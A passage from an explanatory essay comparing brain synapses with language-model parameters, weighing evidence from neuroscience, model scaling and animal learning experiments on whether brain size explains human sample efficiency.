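Branwen rates his own proposal "unlikely" and suggests cheaply testing parts of it first. One test uses arithmetic, which language models can do fairly well without having learned a fully general method. Researchers would set aside the hardest 0.1 per cent of problems, such as those with more digits than the training examples, and use them to compare ordinary training with various catapulting schedules. Average scores could be misleading, because a model that has memorised many answers might do better on common problems. Researchers would instead look for a steeper scaling law on the hard problems, which would mean that catapulting eventually overtakes ordinary training even if it starts far behind. They could then examine the network's internals to see whether it had learned a real algorithm for arithmetic.

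Another test would train small image networks with the same kind of schedule and check whether they resist deliberately altered images. Branwen argues that hardly any other theory predicts this for a small network, so a clear success would be informative. Neither test directly addresses network size, but if a small network could jump to a much better solution, that would support the learning schedule as an explanation of human sample efficiency and weaken the case that 100 trillion connections are necessary.

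Results from Kim and colleagues and from Slowrun bear on some parts of the idea. Branwen cites them as consistent with it because both found that heavy regularisation, many passes and more parameters reduce the data needed. The loss curves in Kim and colleagues' runs also support the idea. With high weight decay, the loss fell slowly for most of training and then dropped quickly near the end to below that of the ordinary run. A researcher who stopped early would have rejected the better recipe, and Branwen thinks the field has made this mistake.

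Other findings are evidence against his hypothesis. Better training recipes have so far improved results only by constant factors, whereas he expects catapulting to change the slope. Kim and colleagues' larger networks also improved smoothly without first memorising the text, so good generalisation doesn't require extreme size or drastic changes in learning rate. By 1.4 billion parameters, increasing the size of the networks brought little further improvement.

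The q0 experiments come closest to the proposed schedule because they raise and lower the learning rate dozens of times on a small body of text. Mandal and colleagues report no sudden leap, and they found very long sequences of cycles wasteful because later copies drifted away from good solutions and performed worse individually. But their networks had only 18 parameters per token, and their learning rates may have been too low to produce the effect Branwen has in mind.

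The full experiment would be expensive but possible. At about six operations per parameter for each token, one pass by a network of 100 trillion parameters through 100 million tokens takes about 6 × 10²² operations, roughly a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3. A hundred passes would take about 20 times as much as GPT-3. Finding the right settings could take far more computation than the final run, because the best weight decay and number of passes change with size, and a poor choice can make a larger network perform worse than a smaller one. A single failed run would therefore be weak evidence against the idea. To test whether size is what matters, researchers would need to tune networks at several sizes between a billion and 100 trillion parameters, train them all on the same text, and see whether the largest depart from the curve that the smaller ones follow.

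## Can synapses be counted as parameters?

The figure of 500,000 synapses per word assumes that the brain has about 100 trillion synapses and that each is equivalent to one parameter. The synapse count is uncertain by a factor of a few. The number of parameters equivalent to one synapse is much less certain, and at the low end of its plausible range, the brain has no more equivalent parameters than a frontier model.

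### How many synapses does a brain have?

Anatomists estimate the number of synapses in a brain region by multiplying its volume by its synapse density. *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001) applies this method to the brains of five young men, examined after death. The researchers estimated the volume of the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, by laying a grid of points over slices of it, and the density by counting synapses in small blocks of tissue under an electron microscope. The average was 164 trillion synapses in the neocortex alone. The standard deviation between brains was about 28 trillion, but roughly two-thirds of the variance came from imprecise counting, so the brains themselves probably differed less.

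*Aging and the human neocortex* (2003) gives a similar figure of about 150 trillion. The entry *Number of synapses in cerebral cortex* in BioNumbers, a database of biological measurements, gives the same figure, along with an estimate of 20 billion neocortical neurons averaging 7,000 connections each. It cites the 2003 paper for these numbers, so it isn't an independent check.

Other measurements of density imply very different totals. *Synaptic density in human frontal cortex* (1979) reports 1.1 billion synapses per cubic millimetre in one layer of the adult frontal cortex. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* assumes 660 million throughout. The most detailed map comes from Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues, in *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*. They cut a piece of a woman's temporal cortex into about 5,000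 slices, imaged every slice, and trained software to find the synapses. After correcting for the software's errors, they estimated 153 million synapses in 1.05 cubic millimetres. If the neocortex has a volume of about 500 cubic centimetres, a common round figure, these densities imply the following totals:

| Source | Synapses per cubic millimetre | Implied neocortical total |
|---|---|---|
| *Synaptic density in human frontal cortex* | 1,105 million | 550 trillion |
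| *Multi-scale spiking network model* | 660 million | 330 trillion |
| *Total regional and global number of synapses* | 330 million | 164 trillion |
| Shapson-Coe and colleagues | 146 million | 73 trillion |

The highest and lowest figures each come from a single region, and the lowest includes some white matter, which has few synapses. The woman also had epilepsy, which could have altered the tissue. The total of 164 trillion is the best of these because the researchers sampled all four major regions of the neocortex and measured its volume in the same brains.

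Multiplying the number of neurons by the number of synapses per neuron gives an even wider range. *On human nanoscale synaptome* considers cases from 30 to 138 billion neurons, with 1,000 to 30,000 synapses each. It halves the product because every synapse belongs to two neurons. The resulting estimates run from 15 trillion to about 2,000 trillion synapses.

The neocortical counts leave out the rest of the brain, where most of the neurons are. According to *The uniqueness of the human brain*, only about 16 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebral cortex. Most of the others are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. But the typical cerebellar neuron is a granule cell with just a handful of inputs, so the cerebellum's share of synapses is probably much smaller than its share of neurons. There seems to be no synapse count for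 the cerebellum comparable to the neocortical one.

The count also changes with age. In the 1979 study, which covered 21 brains, newborns had about as many synapses per cubic millimetre as adults, although the synapses looked immature. Density peaked between the ages of one and two, at about 50 per cent above the adult average, and fell until about 16. The total number of synapses need not be 50 per cent higher at the peak, because a young child's brain is still growing. Even so, children do much of their language learning while synapse density in the frontal cortex is falling, whereas an ordinary artificial network keeps the same number of parameters throughout training.

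### Why a synapse may be worth less than a parameter

In training, a parameter is typically a 16-bit number, which can take 65,536 values. The strength of a synapse is a physical property that fluctuates, so it has far fewer distinguishable values. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) estimated how many. They looked for places in the rat hippocampus, a region involved in forming memories, where the same axon (a neuron's output fibre) met the same dendrite (an input branch) twice. The two synapses have had the same history of signals, so learning should have made them equally strong. Any difference in their strength shows how imprecisely learning sets it.

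The researchers found 17 such pairs in three animals. They compared the volumes of the spine heads, which are small bulbs on the receiving side of synapses. A spine head's size closely tracks the strength of its synapse. Within a pair, the volumes typically had a standard deviation of only 8.3 per cent of their mean, while volumes across the tissue varied by a factor of 60. If neighbouring size levels must be two standard deviations apart, each is about 18 per cent larger than the last, and 26 levels fit into the range. A synapse with 26 possible strengths can store log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits.

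Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, reanalysed the main block of tissue by sorting the spine heads into non-overlapping bins. They found 24 sizes, with a standard error of more than five. Some sizes were more common than others, which reduced the information from 4.6 to 4.1 bits. Karbowski and Urban (2023), in *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, used data from several mammals, including people, and estimated only 2 to 3 bits for volume and area. The lowest figure would be a single bit, because *Attractor neural networks with double well synapses* cites a few experiments in which synapses seemed to switch between two strengths.

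These figures are not much lower than those for a parameter. Engineers often run trained models with only 4 bits per parameter. *How much do language models memorize?* estimates that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, regardless of how many bits are used to represent each one. Limited precision therefore reduces a synapse's worth to about a quarter of a parameter at worst, and may not reduce it below a whole one.

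Precision may be a bigger problem for learning than for storage. A signal arriving at a synapse releases a chemical transmitter only some of the time. If it does so with probability p, Bartol and colleagues calculate that averaging away the randomness takes at least

n = (1 − p) / (p × 0.083²)

signals, where 0.083 is the variation they measured. If p is 0.2, that is about 580 signals, or nearly ten minutes at one signal a second. On this account, a brief experience could not set a synapse precisely to one of 26 levels, although it could still push the strength up or down.

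The same randomness affects every signal the brain sends. *Noisy Synaptic Conductance* reports that about half the signals arriving at most synapses release no transmitter. *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma* reports that even in some connections with as many as ten release sites, the chance that every site fails is 0.3 to 0.4. *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex* describes large release areas and large stores of transmitter in the deep layers of the human cortex, which may make human synapses more reliable.

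An unreliable synapse still stores its strength, and a neuron can average over many inputs, so a 50% signal failure rate would not justify halving the brain's parameter count. Random failures may even be useful. *Presynaptic stochasticity* argues that they save energy and help a network learn new things without losing old ones. Engineers use a similar technique called dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to discourage memorising.

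Several synapses can also join the same two cells, where an artificial network would have one parameter. Shapson-Coe and colleagues found that 96.5 per cent of connections in their map had just one synapse, but the software often broke axons into pieces, which hides repeated contacts. When they corrected one axon by hand, 72 per cent of its 397 partner cells received one synapse, 16 per cent received two, and one cell received 53. The average was at least about 1.6 synapses per partner, though they had picked this axon because it had an unusually strong connection. *Morpho-electric diversity of human hippocampal CA1 pyramidal neurons* cites an average of 1.2 synapses in one part of the rodent hippocampus and an upper limit of five between certain human cortical cells.

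Multiple synapses from one neuron to another are not necessarily redundant. *Parallel synapses with transmission nonlinearities enhance neuronal classification capacity* models a neuron in which each synapse has its own nonlinear response to its input. Several parallel synapses can together approximate a more complicated response than a single weight could, which lets the neuron learn to classify substantially more patterns.

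Artificial networks also reuse their parameters. An image network can apply the same edge detector across a whole picture, and a transformer uses the same parameters at every position in a text. The visual cortex needs a separate copy of each detector for each part of the visual field. Knoche thinks this duplication matters little overall, because the early visual areas hold only a few per cent of the brain's synapses. It should matter even less for language, since words reach the brain one after another and can pass through the same circuits.

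Finally, much of the brain does other things while a person reads or talks, such as seeing, moving and regulating the body, whereas a language model can use all its parameters for text. But a frontier model also uses much of its capacity for chemistry, computer code and dozens of languages that a given conversation doesn't need, so it would be unfair to discount only the brain's synapse count.

### Why a synapse may be worth more

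In an artificial network, a unit adds up its weighted inputs and applies a simple function to the total. In a real neuron, the dendrites do some computing before the signals reach the cell body. Beniaguev and colleagues (2021, discussed by Knoche) trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron, and a good imitation took five to eight layers. If a single neuron is equivalent to a small deep network, counting its synapses could badly underestimate what it can compute.

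Knoche himself gives several reasons for caution. Nobody ran the reverse test, so imitating an artificial unit with real neurons might take just as many resources. The resources needed per neuron might also fall in a larger network. And much of what the imitation reproduced may not matter to the brain. Byrnes compares a neuron to a transistor, which takes 22 parameters to describe physically, although a computer uses it only as a switch. Also, if the physics of a dendrite is fixed, it gives the neuron more computing power without adding parameters for learning to adjust.

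Dendrites could add storage if learning can move synapses between branches. *Morpho-electric diversity* uses a formula that treats a neuron as m separate branches, each with k synapses drawn from d input cells. The neuron's capacity is then proportional to the logarithm of

C(C(k + d − 1, k) + m − 1, m),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This counts the distinct ways to distribute the inputs among the branches. For a neuron with 10,000 synapses and 2,000 input cells, ten separate branches give about 3.5 times the capacity of a single pool. The gain depends on how independent the branches really are, and on whether an adult brain can rewire itself so freely.

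The wiring between cells may also store information. *Cellular computation and cognition* argues that ignoring changes in wiring would massively underestimate the brain's storage. It calculates that a complete table of which of 10 billion cortical neurons connect to which would hold 10²⁰ bits, though it calls such a table absurd in practice. Its more cautious estimate of 10¹¹ bits assumes that each neuron can make or withdraw a connection with ten others. That would add almost nothing to the roughly 7.7 × 10¹⁴ bits that 164 trillion synapses already hold at 4.7 bits each.

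Besides the lasting changes that store memories, a synapse can also strengthen or weaken for a fraction of a second after each signal. *Interactions between long- and short-term synaptic plasticity transform temporal neural representations* shows that a model neuron with fixed synapses could store no more patterns when each input sent many signals than when it sent one, because every signal from an input had the same weight. A synapse that changes from one signal to the next can give each signal a different weight. Transformers have a rough counterpart in attention, which changes how much each earlier token counts without changing any parameter, so these short-term changes may not give the brain an advantage.

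### A low and a high estimate

Combining these corrections gives a rough range. The low estimate assumes that five synapses make one connection, that a synapse stores one bit while a parameter stores four, and that a tenth of the brain serves any one skill. The tenth is a guess. The high estimate starts from AI Impacts' upper figure of 320 trillion synapses, applies none of these reductions, and adds the gain from separate dendritic branches.

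| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 100 trillion | 320 trillion |
| Synapses per connection | 5 | 1 |
| Storage relative to a parameter | 1/4 | 1 |
| Gain from dendritic branches | 1 | 3.5 |
| Effective parameters in the whole brain | 5 trillion | 1,100 trillion |
| Share that serves one skill | 10 per cent | all |
| Effective parameters for that skill | 0.5 trillion | 1,100 trillion |

The low estimate is deliberately harsh. Five two-state synapses acting together can take six different strengths, so dividing by both five and four partly counts the same loss twice. Wright, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Foundation Models*, suggest that human-level intelligence may need 10¹⁵, or even 10¹⁸ or 10²¹, parameters because real neurons behave in more complex ways than artificial ones. The first figure roughly matches the high estimate. The other two would require each synapse to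 count as ten thousand parameters or more, which is far beyond what the evidence on dendrites shows.

The brain could be anywhere from the same size as a frontier model of 5 trillion parameters to 220 times larger. If they are the same size, size can't explain why people learn from less data. Even a much larger brain would gain little from its extra size. Under the Chinchilla formula with corrected constants, a network 20 times larger than a compute-optimal model needs 4.1 times less data, and one 220 times larger needs 5.7 times less. So even if each synapse is equivalent to many parameters, size can explain the difference in data only if the formula fails for very large networks.

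### How large are frontier models?

The other side of the comparison is uncertain too. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their leading models, so outsiders estimate them from prices, speeds and rumours. Developers who release their models' parameters for download do disclose sizes, but those models tend to be smaller. The last column compares each model with the 164 trillion synapses of the neocortex:

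| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Basis | Synapses per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 175 billion | Disclosed | 940 |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | 405 billion | 405 billion | Disclosed | 400 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | Disclosed | 240 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | Disclosed | 160 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 1.8 trillion | Unknown | Estimated | 90 |
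| Patel's frontier model (2026) | 5 trillion | Unknown | Estimated | 33 |
| Claude Mythos (2026) | 10 trillion | Unknown | Rumoured | 16 |

In 2026, Wright and colleagues put the largest networks at about a trillion parameters, well below the estimates by Patel and Knoche. The brain's apparent advantage for 2026 therefore ranges from 16-fold to 164-fold, before any correction for how many parameters a synapse is equivalent to.

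DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. The total number of parameters limits what such a model can store, but the computing needed for each token depends on the number of parameters active for it. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 6 per cent of its parameters for each token.

This kind of sparsity changes how much data a model needs. Each expert learns only from the small share of training tokens that the router sends to it. By one rough estimate, a compute-optimal model that activates a thirty-second of its parameters needs about six times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model, in which every parameter is active. Because it has 32 times as many total parameters as active ones, it needs only about a fifth as many tokens per total parameter as the dense model. Whether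 a mixture-of-experts model needs more or less data per parameter than a dense one therefore depends on which parameters are counted. At a given total size, a dense model would normally learn more from the same text, because every token trains every parameter.

Synapses are closer to total parameters than to active ones, since a synapse stores its strength whether or not it is in use. The brain's activity is also sparse. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) uses an average rate of 0.7 signals per neuron per second and a speaking rate of about 200 words a minute. At those rates, the average synapse receives about 0.2 signals during each word, which comes to some 20 trillion signals across 100 trillion synapses. That is more than 500 times the number of parameters DeepSeek-V3 uses for a token, although most of the brain's signals have nothing to do with the word. If large networks are efficient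 because they do more computing on each example, comparing synapses with total parameters understates the brain's advantage.

### Why do models with fewer connections know more facts?

If the brain is so much larger, it is strange that people know so many fewer facts than a language model. Hinton suggested in 2023 that this may be because backpropagation, the standard method of working out how each parameter should change to reduce the error, is a better learning algorithm than the brain's.

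By rough estimates, the difference in storage capacity is even larger. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model can hold about 450 gigabytes. At 4.7 bits per synapse, the neocortex could hold about 96 terabytes, over 200 times as much. Using the same method, Olin-Ammentorp calculates 59 to 590 terabytes for the whole brain, based on 100 to 1,000 trillion synapses.

But knowledge per connection mostly measures how much text each learner received, and a person has never come across most of what the model knows. Knoche estimates that a typical token carries about 4 bits of information. At that rate, the 200 million words a person encounters by adulthood contain about 100 megabytes, roughly a millionth of what the neocortex could store. Llama 3.1's 15 trillion training tokens contain about 7.5 terabytes, some 40 times what its 405 billion parameters could hold. The model has to compress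 its text heavily to keep as much as it can, and the brain doesn't need to.

Some AI researchers make a similar argument from skills instead of facts. Image and speech models reach human level with between 1 and 10 billion parameters, and language models with 70 billion can do much of what most people can do with text. Small models also improved quickly once developers trained them on more data, and models with 7 billion parameters came to outperform GPT-3, which had 25 times as many. If a skill fits into so few parameters, the brain seems to use its synapses wastefully, perhaps because of too little data, biological limits on its wiring, or a poorer learning rule. Animals with much smaller brains also see and hear very well, which suggests that the human brain has far more synapses than those skills require.

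The strongest reply is that a network fitted to scarce data should look wasteful in this way. According to Knoche, evolution fitted the brain to scarce data, while developers have had plenty of text and good reason to keep their models small. The distillation experiments support part of this reply, because small networks could hold skills they had not learned through ordinary training. The number of parameters needed to store a skill is therefore a poor guide to the number needed to learn it.

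This reply explains how a large brain could hold few facts, but it doesn't show that the extra synapses reduce the amount of data people need to learn. A brain with many synapses and a poor learning rule would also hold few facts. The reply is also weaker for experience as a whole than for language. Knoche estimates that the eyes send the brain about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits by the age of 12, roughly three times what the neocortex could store, although much of that input is repetitive.

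Hinton's inference needs a comparison in which both learners receive the same material. People forget most of what they read even though they seem to have ample room for it, which is some evidence that the brain is worse at storing facts. But in the experiment with 200 documents, language models with 70 billion parameters could also reproduce only about 5 per cent of the text after a single pass. Someone who had read the same documents once could probably recite even less but might explain them better, and counting facts per connection doesn't measure how well a learner can explain them.

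## Do animals with more synapses learn from fewer examples?

Comparing animals avoids the problem of converting synapses into parameters. If having more synapses makes brains sample-efficient, a species or individual with more of them should need fewer trials to learn the same task. Brains vary widely in size. According to the textbook chapter *Why a Bigger Brain?*, the cerebral cortex has about 10 million neurons in a mouse, 1 billion in a macaque monkey and 10 billion in a person. A mouse's whole brain has 500 times as many neurons as a fly's. Researchers rarely have synapse counts for the animals they train, so they usually compare brain weight or number of neurons.

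### Why a larger circuit could learn faster

In *Fundamental bounds on learning performance in neural circuits*, Raman and O'Leary (2018) simulated networks that learned to copy the behaviour of another, fixed network. Even the smallest learner could in principle copy it perfectly, and the larger ones had extra neurons in their inner layers. They added noise to every learning update, because a brain probably can't work out exactly how each synapse should change. After 1,000 training cycles, the larger networks had learned faster and made smaller errors. When each synapse also fluctuated randomly on its own, extra size helped only up to a point and then made learning worse.

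We can picture the network's error as the height of a landscape in which every synapse adds a direction of movement. Learning means moving downhill. Feedback arrives only at intervals, so the network often moves in a direction that is out of date or slightly wrong. Such a step still leads downhill if the slope is even, but it may soon lead uphill if the ground curves sharply. Redundant neurons make the slope steeper relative to its curvature, so the same imperfect step reduces the error more.

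The calculation divides the average change in the synapses between one piece of feedback and the next into three parts. Let γ₁ be the rate of change in the right direction and γ₂ the rate of change in wrong directions, caused by the learning rule or by other processes that affect the whole network. Let γ₃ measure each synapse's own random fluctuation. With N synapses and a time T between pieces of feedback, the squared size of the average change is

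γ₁² + γ₂² + γ₃² N / T.

A larger network spreads the wrong changes in the second term over more synapses, which makes them less harmful. But the third term grows with N, because every new synapse brings its own noise. The best size balances the two effects. When wrong changes far outweigh right ones, the approximate formula that Raman and O’Leary derive for layered networks reduces to

N ≈ T γ₂² / γ₃².

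At that size, the synapses' own noise adds up to as much as the wrong changes. Halving the fluctuation of each synapse would quadruple the best size. The best size is also larger for more complex tasks, and smaller when the learning rule is more accurate.

That last result weakens the model's support for the size explanation. Extra neurons help in the model because its learning rule is inaccurate. Artificial networks have less of this problem because backpropagation calculates the downhill direction exactly for each batch of examples. A brain might need many of its synapses just to make up for a cruder learning rule, rather than to outperform an artificial network.

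The benefit of having more synapses also depends on the learning rule. *Frozen algorithms* (Raman and O'Leary, 2021) considers a trial-and-error rule that changes all the synapses at random, keeps the change if behaviour improves and reverses it otherwise. The more synapses there are, the less closely a random change matches the useful direction, and this can cancel the advantage of size. Extra neurons help only if a rule's accuracy falls more slowly than this one's as the circuit grows, and the benefit might appear only in extremely large circuits. Fruit flies may reduce the problem by dividing learning among the 15 compartments of the mushroom body, which learns associations with odours. Different compartments receive different feedback signals.

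*Maximization of Learning Speed in the Motor Cortex Due to Neuronal Redundancy* presents a separate model, which suggests that learning speed depends less on the total number of neurons than on how far it exceeds the number of things the brain must control in a task. Both accounts imply that a large brain could learn even simple tasks faster than a small one.

### Simple associations need few synapses

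Animals with tiny brains can learn simple associations from few examples. A honeybee has roughly a million neurons and can learn to associate an odour with sugar after a single pairing.

Meister (2022), in *Learning, fast and slow*, compared learning across species by estimating how many bits of information each task requires. Choosing correctly between two equally likely actions takes one bit, and picking one animal name out of 26 takes 4.7. The estimates are rough, but the differences between tasks are huge:

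| Learner and task | Information learned | Trials or successes |
|---|---|---|
| Rat or mouse, fearing a signal paired with a shock | 1 bit | 1 |
| Child, learning an animal's name | 4.7 bits | A few |
| Cat, escaping from a puzzle box | About 8 bits | 5 to 20 |
| Mouse, finding the way through a labyrinth | 9 bits | About 10 |
| Macaque, reaching to one of eight places after a brief cue | Up to 24 bits | 8,500 |
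| Mouse, turning a wheel towards an image | Less than 1 bit | About 10,000 |
| Rat, tapping twice with a 0.7-second gap | 0.55 bits | About 14,000 |

Rodents, cats and children all learn about one bit per success on the tasks that suit them. A mouse learns roughly 10,000 times as much per trial in the labyrinth as at the wheel, with the same brain, so something other than the number of synapses must explain the difference. One possible explanation is inborn expectations about what tends to cause what.

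Meister also describes a simple circuit that learns from one example. Each stimulus activates its own neuron, and each action is triggered by its own neuron. The synapse between a stimulus neuron and an action neuron strengthens when both are active. Each pairing changes only one synapse, so the circuit can learn it in a single trial without disturbing other pairings. The circuit would need 10,000 synapses to be able to link any of 100 stimuli to any of 100 actions. If the stimuli activate overlapping groups of neurons instead, the memories interfere with one another.

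Extra neurons can help by giving each event a more distinct pattern of activity. In primates, the number of neurons grows at least a hundredfold along the pathway from the eye to the visual cortex. But once the patterns are distinct enough for a brain to learn an association in one trial, more neurons can't reduce the number of trials further.

Where learning is slower, brain size may still make some difference. In *Brain size predicts learning abilities in bees* (2021), Collado, Montaner and colleagues tested 120 wild bees from 16 species. Each bee had seven training trials with a blue and a yellow strip, one dipped in sugar solution and the other in water. In a final test without sugar, the bees had an estimated 64 per cent chance of choosing the right colour (guessing would give 50 per cent), and species with heavier brains did better.

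The result was clearer for absolute brain weight than for brain weight relative to body size. The researchers report an effect for both, but their range of plausible values for the relative effect includes zero. Absolute weight is more relevant here because the question is about the total number of synapses, regardless of body size. But it is harder to interpret because larger bees differ from smaller ones in many other ways.

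Chittka and Niven (2009), in *Are bigger brains better?*, argue that large brains are partly a consequence of large bodies, which need larger neurons. Larger brains also contain more copies of the same circuits, which add precision, detail, storage and parallel processing. They doubt that these additions produce new kinds of behaviour, and think the way circuits connect may matter more. Even if they are right, the added precision and storage could still reduce the number of examples an animal needs.

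### Why trial counts are hard to compare

An animal may learn slowly because it can't perceive the stimulus well, finds the required response awkward or doesn't much want the reward. The psychologist Macphail argued in 1987 that such factors could explain most of the apparent differences in intelligence between vertebrate species. Zentall (2021), in *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, defends this view with decades of experiments on pigeons.

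In one series of experiments, pigeons had to peck whichever stimulus differed from the rest. With three stimuli, they learned almost nothing beyond a preference for one colour. With five they learned rapidly, and with 25 very quickly, even though they were much less likely to guess the right location by chance. The odd stimulus presumably stood out better when more stimuli surrounded it. An experimenter who had tried only three stimuli might have concluded that pigeons couldn't learn the task.

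In *Divergent Solutions to Visual Problem Solving across Mammalian Species* (2018), Mustafar, Harvey and colleagues trained two macaques, six tree shrews and four rats to pick a flickering light from three lights. Tree shrews are small relatives of primates, with brains many times smaller than a macaque's. Over the first five days, the tree shrews improved about as fast as the monkeys, even though the monkeys completed about 60 per cent more trials a day. The rats improved more slowly, but vision could explain this better than brain size does, because rats are mainly active at night and the other two species are active by day. The rats also relied more on where they had recently found food than on the lights.

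Differences in motivation can bias a comparison of learning. Collado and colleagues left out another 45 bees, from three genera, because the bees ignored the strips or didn't complete the procedure. If those bees were also poor learners, leaving them out could have changed the relation between brain size and learning in either direction.

### Breeding guppies for larger brains

Comparisons within a species avoid many of these problems. Researchers in Sweden bred guppies for large or small brains relative to their bodies. After five generations, the two groups differed by 15 per cent in relative brain size and 12 per cent in number of neurons.

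In *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning test*, Boussard, Buechel and colleagues (2020) trained 96 females from these lines to find food under a red or a yellow disc. After 30 trials, the small-brained fish chose correctly 93 per cent of the time and the large-brained fish 98 per cent, but brain size had no statistically significant effect. The researchers then switched the rewarded colour ten times, with 30 trials after each switch. Large-brained fish improved more steeply within each set of 30 trials, but the two groups performed about equally well on the last day.

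The large-brained fish also seemed to remember the earlier lesson better. After a two-day break, they were more likely to go to the colour that had held food before the switch, although this counted as an error.

Other tests on these lines also found advantages. In *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defend their earlier finding that large-brained females did better at a learning task, which other researchers had questioned. In *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search learning task*, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014) found that large-brained males were faster to learn the route through a maze to a female.

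However, breeding the fish for brain size may have changed their personality as well as their learning. *Artificial selection on relative brain size*, a study of fish from the same project, reports a genetic link between larger brains and a more proactive personality. A bolder fish might explore a maze sooner and so appear to learn faster.

The difference in size is also too small to test the idea well. Having 12 per cent more parameters would reduce the data a compute-optimal language model needs by only about a tenth. A similar reduction would take 30 trials down to about 27, a difference this experiment could easily have missed. The guppy results are therefore compatible with a modest benefit from size, but they do not support the steep benefit that the strong size explanation requires.

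### Brain size and learning in people

In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern Branwen accepts that larger brains contribute to higher intelligence in people, but considers the effect surprisingly small. Large studies typically find a correlation of around 0.25 between brain volume and test scores, which would mean volume accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in scores. Healthy adults, like the guppies, differ too little in brain size to reveal much about the effect of a tenfold or hundredfold difference. Intelligence tests also measure reasoning and knowledge rather than how many examples people needed to learn what they know.

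Removing a hemisphere is a much larger change. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one half of a child's cerebrum to stop severe epilepsy. Many of these children still learn to speak, especially if the damage or surgery came early, but many also have lasting problems with movement, language or learning.

If the brain is 20 times the size of a frontier model, the strong size explanation requires each doubling in size to cut the data needed by a factor of about 14. If that rate held up to the size of a whole brain, a child with half the usual synapses would need 14 times as much language, which means 14 years of listening for every year another child needs. Even if the data gap between people and models were only a thousandfold, the child would need about five times as much. Early recovery of language is strong evidence against an effect this steep at the brain's full size.

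A defender of the size explanation could reply that the benefit levels off before a network reaches the size of half a brain, or that the remaining half might keep more synapses than usual. But if the benefit levels off that early, the effect at smaller sizes has to be even steeper. The whole saving would have to come from a tenfold increase over a frontier model, with each doubling cutting the data by a factor of about 32.

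Children also become far more capable while synapse density in their frontal cortex falls by about a third from its early peak. If the number of synapses directly determined sample efficiency, toddlers should learn most new tasks from fewer examples than teenagers do. Children seem to have the clearest advantage in language, but Gwern Branwen argues that this is mostly because they spend more hours learning it, and that an adult who studied as intensively would not need 18 years to reach a native speaker's level.

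This evidence is weaker than it looks, because teenagers and adults can use what they already know. The brain may also remove the synapses that contribute least. The decline could even help learning, since Raman and O'Leary's model predicts that when connections are noisy, a circuit above its best size learns better with fewer of them. They point out that several developmental disorders involve both unusually dense connections in the cortex and learning difficulties. That fits the model, but the disorders could also cause each of these separately.

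### Learning that transfers to new problems

Small brains can learn simple associations in one or a few trials, so any large advantage of size would have to appear in learning that is more abstract or transfers more widely. The classic test is the learning set, in which an animal solves many similar problems and gradually learns to solve new ones faster. In 1949, Harry Harlow gave rhesus macaques 344 pairs of objects, with food always under the same object of a pair. The monkeys had to guess on the first trial with a new pair, but could tell from the result which object to choose next. By the end, that one trial was enough for them to choose correctly almost every time on the second.

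Reaching that efficiency took a lot of earlier practice. Zentall reports that second-trial accuracy rose from about 65 to 98 per cent after about 60 problems. *Going back to “basics”* (Rivas-Blanco, Monteiro and colleagues, 2024) describes near-perfect performance only after hundreds of pairs. Other species rarely did as well. Pigeons chose correctly on about 60 per cent of second trials, but they had only 120 problems. Rivas-Blanco and colleagues suggest that other species may have done worse because they had less practice in many cases.

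The sense that a task relies on also affects the results. Rats trained with objects reached only about 75 per cent correct over the second to tenth trials after 78 problems. When researchers used odours instead, rats improved much faster and rivalled the monkeys. A macaque's cortex has roughly 100 times as many neurons as a rodent's, so this result is hard to reconcile with a strong effect of size, even on learning to learn.

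Some differences between species remain. In *Serial visual reversal learning in captive black-handed spider monkeys*, monkeys learned which stimulus brought a reward, and then the rewarded stimulus was switched repeatedly. They needed an average of 25.8 sessions to learn the first switch, but only four to learn the fifth. The guppies in Boussard and colleagues' experiment got worse over successive switches, whatever their brain size. But the monkeys trained on each switch until they had learned it, while the fish always had 30 trials, so the fish often faced a new switch before they had learned the previous one.

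People differ most clearly from other animals in applying a learned rule to new stimuli. *Feature- versus rule-based generalization in rats, pigeons and humans* reports experiments in which all three species learned problems where two stimuli together had the opposite outcome from each one alone. They then learned part of a similar problem with new stimuli and were tested on what they expected from the rest. Most people applied the rule of opposites, but every rat and pigeon judged the new combinations by their parts, even though all of these animals had mastered the original problems.

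People may do this better because they have more synapses, but they also have language, years of schooling and differently organised brains. Some abstract rules don't require a large brain. *Visual Discrimination Task in Guppies Using a Simultaneous Matching-to-Sample Procedure* mentions reports that honeybees can learn to choose the colour that matches a sample, and Chittka and Niven describe simple forms of rule learning and categorisation in bees. A better test of size would take animals with very different numbers of synapses and compare how many examples they need before they apply the same rule to new stimuli. The stimuli and rewards would have to suit each species.

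## How much of the gap comes from evolution, earlier learning and the senses?

People who were given the same rule-learning problems as rats and pigeons already knew a great deal about rules, so their results depended on that knowledge as well as on how their brains learn. A measure of sample efficiency therefore means little unless we also know the learner's prior, meaning the assumptions or built-in structure it has before it sees the data.

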